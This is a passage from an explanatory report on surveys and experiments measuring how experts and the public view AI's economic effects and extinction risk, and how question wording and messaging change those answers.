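Anthropic also fed each person's answers into its own economic model, which implied growth of 5.4% in 2030 for the median US adult and 17.1% for the median member of staff. Respondents did not have to forecast growth themselves, and people who do so give much lower figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the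 public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 and annual growth of about 2.5%. Answers differed much less between groups than within them.

### Who is more worried

The table compares answers from the four studies. Where people gave a forecast, "more worried" means that they expected a worse outcome.

| Study | Question | Experts or staff | Public | More worried |
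|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% | Public |
| McClain and colleagues | Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% | Public |
| McClain and colleagues | Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | Little difference |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Chance that AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 | 62% | 35% | Experts |
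| Forecasting Research Institute | Chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% | Not reported | Unknown |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68% | 67% | Little difference |
| Karger and colleagues | Expected annual economic growth | About 2.5% | About 2.5% | Little difference |
| Sacher and colleagues | US unemployment in 2030 | Mostly above 12% | Mostly 8% or less | Anthropic staff |

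Surveys disagree even about whether experts or the public are more pessimistic about jobs. In Pew's 2024 survey, 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years. Two years later, Anthropic's staff were more pessimistic about unemployment than US workers were. AI had improved a great deal in between, which may have changed experts' minds, but the two groups of experts were also very different. Anthropic's staff all worked for a company at the forefront of AI, while most of the conference speakers Pew surveyed did not.

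### What could explain the gaps

Different expectations of AI's abilities explain some of these results well. People who think AI will soon be able to run a laboratory or a power grid have reason to expect larger benefits and larger accidents, and the institute's experts expected more of each than the public did. The experts' forecasts of catastrophe were also five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. The best test would be to ask experts and the public to imagine the same scenario and compare their answers. If the gap disappeared, expectations about progress would be the likely cause.

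Anthropic's surveys come close to such a test for unemployment. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that this link was very similar in the two groups. Staff and the public therefore seem to largely agree about what capable AI would do to jobs, and to disagree mainly about how capable it will be. This result can't be applied to extinction, which depends on whether people can control advanced AI as well as on how soon it arrives.

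But low expectations of AI's abilities can't explain why the public was more worried about jobs in Pew's survey. If people doubted that AI would become very capable, they should have expected it to replace fewer workers. They did for truck drivers, where 62% of experts and only 33% of the public expected fewer jobs. For musicians, teachers and doctors, the public was more likely than the experts to expect losses. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreements about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from beliefs about how quickly it would arrive.

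Experience with AI may also shape expectations. Among Americans who regularly used AI at work, 56% thought it would be able to do at least seven of Anthropic's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Using AI may make people expect more from it, or people who expect more may be keener to use it. A large gap remains between Anthropic's staff and other regular users, even those in technical jobs. Americans in that group thought AI could do 40% of their work by 2030, compared with 75% for the staff.

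Part of the remaining gap could come from employees' stake in the industry. TecnoAndroid points out that Anthropic sells AI and that its value depends on what investors think AI will be able to do. Its employees chose to work there and may own shares, so they have reasons to believe in rapid progress. They can also try unreleased models and have larger budgets for using AI, so they may know something that outsiders don't. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, who co-wrote the study, says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI. The survey can't separate self-interest from inside knowledge, because the same people have both. But wanting to make AI look attractive would not lead staff to predict unemployment above 12%.

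Studies that include several kinds of expert suggest that a financial stake in AI affects forecasts less than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals in the first three rounds of forecasts. If self-interest drove the forecasts, those from industry should have differed from the rest. However, the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies, so the people with the most to gain may still be an exception.

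Where experts work seems to affect their trust in companies. Pew Research Center found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so the industry experts were not simply more trusting in general.

Trust doesn't explain much of the gap between experts and the public, however. In Pew's survey, 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in companies, and 62% and 53% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Differences of four and nine points are too small to account for the 39-point gap in how many expected AI to be good for the country. Personal expectations fit that gap better, since 76% of experts but only 24% of the public thought AI would benefit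 them. An expert can distrust the companies and still expect a better career because of them. But people's hopes for themselves and for the country may both come from a general optimism about AI, in which case one doesn't explain the other.

Finally, people can make the same prediction and feel differently about it. In the institute's panel, two-thirds of experts and two-thirds of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. In Pew's survey, 57% of the public but only 37% of experts were highly concerned that AI would lead to less connection between people. This would fit with the public minding the loss more, but the comparison is only suggestive because the samples, dates and wording differed. Fears and forecasts also differ on jobs. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses from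 AI, the most common fear in every state. Yet the typical American in the Chicago Fed study expected only a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work, and the economists' forecast was similar.

The economists and the public in that study also made similar forecasts but favored different policies. Only 13.7% of the economists supported a government job guarantee and 37.4% a universal basic income, while the public supported both. Whether a survey would have shown the two groups close together or far apart therefore depended on whether it covered only forecasts or only policy.

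## How wording and answer format change the result

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds instead of a percentage, the median was 1 in 15 million. No other reported change of format has shifted estimates of extinction risk by as much. In April 2023, however, YouGov rearranged a poll about AI and extinction to address critics' objections and got the same result as before. Numerical probabilities are the answers in this field most sensitive to wording and format, while broad opinions for or against AI are much more stable.

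### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 graduates alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters spent months estimating the chances of global disasters and trying to change each other's minds. The graduates were mostly from Britain and the United States, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall medians for experts and superforecasters. The other figures in the table come from the full 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues.

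| Group and format | Extinction by 2100 from any cause | Extinction by 2100 from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Graduates, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, odds | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

To get estimates as odds, the institute recontacted people from the same sample of graduates. It showed them ten example probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

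The graduates' estimate fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The estimate for AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance is equivalent to about 270.

The graduates' view of AI relative to other dangers changed much less with the answer format. Their median estimate for AI was two-fifths of their median for all causes when they answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds.

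One suspected reason for the fall is that a percentage makes people think of whole numbers between 0 and 100. People mostly see percentages in contexts like elections, where both outcomes are reasonably likely, and see long odds in lotteries. In July 2018, an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism asked 395 Americans to type in the percentage chance that humans would die out within 100 years. A fifth typed 0 and 12% typed 1, but only 4% typed anything in between. Somebody who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely has no obvious percentage to give, but can answer "1 in X" with as large an X as they like.

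Rounding probably explains only part of the fall. The median in the 2018 survey was also 5%. If the graduates' percentages had a similar spread, about a quarter of them started below 1% and another 12% at exactly 1%. But at least half of the answers in the odds format were 1 in 15 million or lower, so at least one graduate in seven must have gone from above 1% to one in many millions. That change is too large to be rounding, since people don't round one in many millions up to 3% or 5%.

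The examples may also have affected the answers. People who are unsure of a number tend to stay close to whatever number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Someone who has just read the examples about lightning and presidents may choose a probability for extinction that falls among them. Odds may also feel different from percentages. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than 5%. A person trying to express a certain feeling of danger would therefore choose a smaller probability in odds than in percentages. However, that research concerned how people read numbers, and it would be surprising if this effect explained a factor of 600,000.

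The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't separate these explanations. A better test would randomly assign people to four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or odds) and examples (common or rare).

Medians can also vary widely between samples asked the same question. In several online surveys in 2017, Spencer Greenberg asked people about the chance of extinction within 50 years and offered 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%. Two samples of more than 200 people saw identical wording, but the median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other. If a sample divides almost evenly between people who consider extinction practically impossible and people who take it seriously, a few extra people on one side can move the median by several orders of magnitude. The means in Greenberg's surveys stayed between 11% and 18%.

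### Whether researchers' answers have the same problem

Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that AI researchers are unlikely to also write 5% when they mean one in a million. If they did, the best-known finding about their views, a median answer of 5%, would be worthless. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. Grace also asks what the many answers of 10% or 50% would mean if 5% meant almost nothing. She would not be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a per cent, but correcting them would not change the median.

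The argument about rounding is sound, but it would not have predicted the graduates' answers. Half of them put the chance of extinction from all causes at 5% or more, and the median still fell sharply. Either people write 5% for something they consider negligible, or the examples led the graduates to give numbers they otherwise wouldn't have. Grace's defence works only if the second explanation is right.

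Grace adds that, to her knowledge, only the institute has observed the effect. Even if other surveys confirmed it, she says, the lower answers would not necessarily be more reliable. If the effect were real, she would expect people who think about the subject for longer to come across other rare events and lower their estimates. But researchers who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. This is weaker evidence against the effect than it looks, because someone who quickly concludes that the risk is one in a million has little reason to keep thinking about it.

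The tournament's results partly support Grace. Its superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so people who are used to probabilities will write very small percentages when they mean them. Nearly all of the 29 AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect on the graduates had surprised the team, but expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom already had considered views. The size of the effect among experts is unknown, and the obvious way to measure it would be a survey that asked AI researchers for odds.

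It is also unclear which of the graduates' answers was closer to what they believed. Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once asked to consider them. If so, any question about extinction tends to inflate the answer, and a list of rare events could push it too low. The institute planned to test whether good forecasters can make consistent judgements about tiny probabilities, including in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true odds. It also considered asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning, but this might bring back the anchoring problem.

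### What a median of 15% means

The graduates' 2% is also far below the median of 15% in a June 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, though the most common answer in that survey was only about 1%. It asked US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by the same year the graduates were asked about.

The difference has several possible causes. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the general public may be more worried than graduates. The graduates also estimated the risk of extinction from all causes, and someone who has put that total at 5% can't sensibly put the risk from AI alone at 15%. Rethink Priorities did not ask about other causes in that survey, but suggested doing so in future to learn how people rate the risk from AI by comparison.

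Americans seem to think extinction less likely when they answer in words rather than percentages. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities offered them a scale of verbal answers and estimated that 66% thought it "not at all likely" that AI would cause extinction within ten years, and 46% within 50 years. Yet when it asked for percentages in June, it estimated that only 13% of Americans would answer exactly zero. The June question covered a longer period, which accounts for some of this. But many of the people who say "not at all likely" must also be willing to type 1%, 5% or more, so a median of 15% doesn't mean that the typical American expects extinction as strongly as a bookmaker's 15% would imply.

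Lists of answers can push estimates up as well as down. In 2013 Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries about human extinction from any cause. Their lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled a "slight possibility". In that survey, 24% of people put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, compared with 13% in the 2018 survey, where people typed their own number. The samples differed too, but a person who wants to say "slight possibility" has no reason to type 20% unless the survey gives 20% that label.

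The Harvard audience, whose mean estimate was 50.5%, also chose from a list. Its lowest option, "Under 5%", covered both "very unlikely" and "impossible", and four of the seven options were 40% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives this as one reason to be cautious about comparing the audience with AI researchers, who could enter any number. The Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised the estimates. Still, most of the gap between the researchers' median of 5% and the audience's median of around 50% must come from who attended.

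### When YouGov changed its poll

In a YouGov poll of 3 April 2023, 46% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Some people complained that the earlier questions had frightened respondents. YouGov had first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then about an open letter that called for a pause in AI development and warned of "profound risks to society and humanity".

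YouGov asked again between 7 and 11 April, polling 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about intelligence and put the one about the pause after the questions on extinction. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then about AI alongside eight other threats. People could answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and 10% did. YouGov asked only the others how concerned they were. Again, 46% were concerned, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

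This is good evidence that the earlier questions had not created the concern about AI, but weaker evidence that context makes no difference, because YouGov made all the changes at once. Removing the warning about profound risks should have lowered concern, but several questions about the end of the world could have raised it, and the two effects may have cancelled out. YouGov also barely changed the central question. Pollsters who describe the danger differently get very different results, as the gap between YouGov's 45% in spring 2026 and Quinnipiac's 73% that September suggests.

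YouGov did run a proper experiment on the question about a pause, by giving each respondent one of three versions at random:

| Version | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The letter's warning | 61% | 19% |
| The letter's warning and its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

With about 330 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The version with only the letter's warning had drawn 69% support in the poll of 3 April, so support for that wording changed more between the two polls than it varied across the three wordings in the later one. The earlier poll was taken soon after the letter, when the warning was still news, and it asked the question at a different point in the survey.

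Naming specific threats made a large difference in the April poll. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without mentioning any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Logically, no single cause should have drawn more concern than that, but when YouGov asked about nine possible causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. In all, 83% were concerned about at least one of the nine, so at least 40% of Americans were concerned about a specific cause of human extinction after saying they were not concerned about extinction in general.

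YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed event more likely than a broader one that includes it. A specific cause is easier to picture, and it can remind people of a danger they had forgotten. For AI the difference was only three points, which could be chance.

The choice between "concerned" and "likely" also changed AI's rank among the nine threats, from fifth when YouGov asked about concern to seventh when it asked about likelihood. The gap was largest for an act of God, which 62% thought at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity but only 42% were concerned about. Presumably some believers expect such an end but don't fear it.

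### Agreement with the CAIS statement

The CAIS statement allows a different kind of comparison because several organisations have used almost the same sentence. Rethink Priorities found 59% agreement in June 2023. A month later, the AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI as new institute launches* reported 70%. YouGov did the fieldwork for that poll from 18 to 21 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development*. The two lower rows in the table come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

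| Sample | Date | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,407 US adults, weighted | June 2023 | 59% |
| 1,001 US voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| 89 people at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | March 2026 | 93% |

The sample clearly matters most at the extremes. People who spend an evening hearing that AI could kill everyone are not typical of the public, and neither are Harvard students. The students' age explains some of their scepticism, since Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement among Americans aged 18 to 24. But it estimated that a majority of that age group still supported the statement, so something else about the students, or the year they were surveyed, must have mattered too.

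Agreement also varies by country. In an international survey by the UK government, it ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. One organisation ran the whole survey, so the sponsor can't explain this 16-point gap, although translation might. Public First's *AI safety* reports 48% agreement. The American figures of 59% and 70% are therefore high by international standards.

Answer options probably explain much of the difference between those two American figures. Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, and 12% chose it. Among people who took a side, 69% agreed, almost the same as the AI Policy Institute's 70%. This comparison assumes that the institute's poll had no neutral option or that few voters chose it.

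Rethink Priorities also asked the same people whether they supported or opposed the statement. On this question, 58% supported it, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral, compared with 59% who agreed with it and 26% who disagreed. Some people apparently think the statement is wrong but don't mind if others act on it.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for regulation, announced its launch with this poll. Such a sponsor can choose and order questions to favour its cause, and publicise only the results that support it. Here it used a sentence that CAIS had already written, which left less room for slanted wording. No comparison among these surveys isolates the sponsor's influence, but little difference remains for it to explain once neutral answers are excluded.

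All of these figures could be too high because of agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Some people agree out of politeness, some because thinking of objections takes effort, and some because they are rushing through a paid survey. The usual test is to give half the sample a reversed statement, such as "Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should not be a global priority". If 59% agree with the original and 40% with the reversed version, much of the agreement comes from this bias. None of the published results for the CAIS statement includes such a test.

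Rethink Priorities randomised whether the positive or negative answers came first. This corrects for people who choose whatever is at the top of a list, but not for people who tend to agree with whatever they are asked. The question about support has the same problem, because people inclined to answer "agree" are just as inclined to answer "support".

In Pew's 2021 study, 8% of people in opt-in samples said yes to almost everything. If the same share of Rethink Priorities' sample had agreed automatically, agreement among everyone else would be about 55%. The true share was probably lower, since Rethink Priorities removed people who failed its attention checks. Agreement and disagreement would be level only if about one respondent in six had agreed with a statement they actually rejected. The majority in favour is therefore probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

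Survey methods can distort estimates of rare beliefs far more than estimates of common ones. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, mentions an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

### Five ways of asking about AI in general

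For that reason, Roser used only surveys with random samples when he compared American opinion on AI for the website Our World in Data in November 2026. This rule excludes YouGov's polls and every study based on Prolific, and therefore most of the research on extinction. The five remaining surveys came from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. They took place between March and October 2026, and each had between 1,320 and 3,488 respondents.

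All five surveys found more negative than positive opinions, but the size of the gap depended on the answer options. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of almost six to one, while 37% chose the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, a ratio of about 1.6 to one.

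Those two surveys found almost the same share of negative answers, but their positive shares differed by 25 points. If the two questions measure roughly the same attitude, most people who choose a middle answer lean towards AI when they have to pick a side. In that case, a report that only 9% of Americans are excited about AI would leave out many people with mildly favourable views. Strong views were more often negative, though. Ipsos found that 17% considered AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

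Changes in wording also complicate comparisons over time. Roser notes that Pew's ratio was only about two to one in 2021, and that Pew worded the question differently that year. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew treats the answers as a single trend, but these reassuring examples may have made AI seem more harmless in 2021. If so, opinion has worsened by less than the ratios suggest.

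The five surveys agree about AI in general. Roser also writes that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival, but his evidence is Quinnipiac's 73%, which comes from one poll and one wording. No comparable set of random-sample surveys has yet covered extinction with five different wordings.

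## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Rewording a question can change people's answers without changing their minds. To test whether a message changes minds, researchers give people something to read or hear, then compare their answers with their earlier ones or with those of people who got a different message. In these studies, warnings about an AI catastrophe make people rate it as somewhat more likely, and don't make them much less concerned about present harms. But extinction came last in two tests, one American and one British, of which harms would move people to act. Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about jobs or children instead. Both tests took place before extinction was widely covered in the news in September 2026.

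### Whether catastrophe crowds out other worries

Critics including the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender say that talk of extinction diverts attention from harm AI already does, to the benefit of technology companies. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested it in three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans on 1 February, 3,000 Americans and Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. They recruited all participants through Prolific, in samples balanced by gender and political ideology.

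Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be.

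The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June, or 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating of present harms | Date | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
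| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Researchers usually treat a P value below 0.05 as evidence that a result isn't due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass that threshold by luck, so they adjusted their P values.

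Only one of the seven changes supports the distraction hypothesis. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed the threshold. The larger June experiment did not replicate this result, and its margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 0.2 points. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points. The headlines may therefore have made present harms seem slightly less important, but a large effect is unlikely.

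The experiments also led to the main conclusion of the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes, even when they have just read about catastrophe. However, the three ratings did not measure worry directly. Participants thought AI more capable of causing present harms and thought those harms more likely, but they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same. Even somebody very worried about both would naturally think that harms already happening are more likely within ten years than the end of humanity.

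The critics are also concerned about more than individuals' opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Parliamentary time is limited, so a bill on one risk can displace a bill on another even when people worry about both.

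### One victim or many

A story about one person may alarm readers more than a statistic about thousands. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, and have studied it mostly in charitable giving, where attempts to reproduce it have had mixed results. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues tested whether it also applies to concern about AI. They wrote short stories about dangers including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

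The 1,794 participants, recruited through Prolific in the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. Ward and colleagues don't say how they decided who read which version. Random assignment is normal in such studies, and the comparison between versions depends on it.

Concern rose after every story. It ended up 0.06 points higher among people who read about a single victim than among those who read statistics, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.016) but would be tiny on any ordinary rating scale. Getting people to read either version would help a campaigner more than choosing the better one.

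Participants also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and differences in vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points. Feeling that the danger was easier to control made no difference. Vividness is a plausible explanation, but participants might also have called a story vivid because it alarmed them.

Extinction has no individual victim to write about, because it would kill everyone and has not happened. One reader of *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* doubted that the result applied to extinction at all, and thought that very specific extinction scenarios tended to backfire. But the study's most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, was also an imagined future event, while the other stories came from news reports. People can evidently find a hypothetical danger vivid, though a nerve agent is much easier to picture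 than a machine that takes over the world.

### What makes people willing to act

Campaigners usually want people to act on their concern by signing petitions, writing to politicians and voting. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested which messages Americans thought would make them do so. The Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published it in November 2025.

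The survey reached 1,063 people through five online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025, and the analysts weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. A message scored well if people picked it as most likely more often than as least likely.

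Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction came next, and existential risk had the lowest score.

"Best" in this test means "more motivating than the other messages on the screen". Respondents had to pick a best and a worst message in every question, so one theme had to finish first and another last, even if all six motivated people to act or none did. Messages were combined at random, but every respondent saw a mixture, and there was no control group that saw no messages. The test therefore can't show that a message about jobs increases action, or that a message about extinction reduces it.

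Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, with equal numbers of best and worst choices. A different set of extinction messages might have done better too. But existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

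The theme of weapons of mass destruction had a middling result, better than extinction, even though such weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people. This suggests that the scale of death was not what put respondents off the extinction theme. They may have preferred the weapons theme because they already know what a nuclear or chemical weapon is.

The low score for extinction is compatible with the polls in which most Americans took the threat to humanity seriously, because believing in a risk is different from being willing to act on it. A parent who thinks chatbots are unlikely to harm their child may still sign a petition about it because signing is easy and the demand is clear, while someone who expects AI to kill everyone may do nothing because they can't see how a letter to Congress would help. Even strong concern doesn't always lead people to politics. In the Seismic Foundation's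 focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A British trial came closer to measuring behaviour. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had argued in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that campaigns against AI risk suffer from a "mobilization gap" between concern and participation. It planned to give separate groups messages about different harms and to record actions such as signing a petition as well as intentions. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the results from March 2026. The trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms, and then scored their willingness to act:

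| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores compare harms with one another and are not percentages of people. More than a quarter of participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't break that figure down by which harm they had read about. If those who had read about extinction signed nearly as often as the rest, extinction's low score would matter much less.

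Messages about extinction did badly in both countries, even though the two tests used different methods, so the format of the American test is unlikely to fully explain the result. Messages about jobs did much worse in Britain than in America, ranking behind environmental damage, a theme the American test did not include. Whether a theme comes first therefore depends a good deal on which other themes the researchers include.

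The post also contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which about 300 people attended in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which drew more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. This contrast is weaker evidence than the trial, because signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march and the petitioners were asking for something their local officials could grant.

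### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard University spent about an hour on the case that advanced AI would kill everyone, compared with the minute or two it takes to read a headline or short message. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the rest of the time.

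Kestin and Soares asked attendees at a public event for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, once before the event and once after. About 180 people came, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses the 89 whose answers could be matched. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

The 20-point rise in the median overstates the change, because a modest number of people changing their answers was enough to move it into the next band. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of attendees chose the same band both times. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%.

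Prior knowledge made a clear difference to who moved. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
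| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' estimates most likely moved more because the arguments were new to them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so newcomers did not simply have more room to rise. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and two (20%) lowered theirs, too few to show that the event made experts less worried.

The share of attendees who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and newcomers' confidence rose most. An hour of discussion may have clarified their thinking, but it may also have made a hard question feel easier than it is.

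The study has serious limits. The audience had chosen to attend, and people with no interest in the subject might react differently. There was no control group, such as an audience at a lecture on another topic, so it is unknown how many people would have changed their answer just because they were asked twice. Attendees could also guess which answer Soares hoped for, and might have felt some pressure to give it even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk failed to persuade them, the remaining answers overstate its effect.

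Respondents were asked about their prior knowledge after the event, which could distort the table. Those who found the arguments striking might underestimate how much they had known, and those who were unimpressed might overestimate it. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, so he had an interest in the result.

### How large the effects are and how long they last

Most people don't change their minds about extinction after one article or one talk, but the average moves a little. In its early experiments with articles and videos, the Existential Risk Observatory also asked participants for the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The mean rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. The Harvard audience's mean rose by a similar amount, six points, although that audience started at more than 50% and heard a much longer argument.

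Neither study had a control group. The best evidence that messages cause such changes therefore comes from the Zurich experiments, which randomized who read about catastrophe. The effect in those experiments was also small. A few headlines don't make an indifferent person alarmed, though seeing similar headlines every week could matter.

Little is known about how long the changes last. The Observatory did not follow up its participants, but it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. At that rate, its seven-point rise would shrink to between three and four points. Kestin and Soares collected their last answers before the audience went home. A new opinion could fade as people return to their usual concerns, or it could grow if they start to notice news about AI they would once have skipped. Researchers could find out by questioning the same people again a month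 later.

### The advice to avoid talk of extinction

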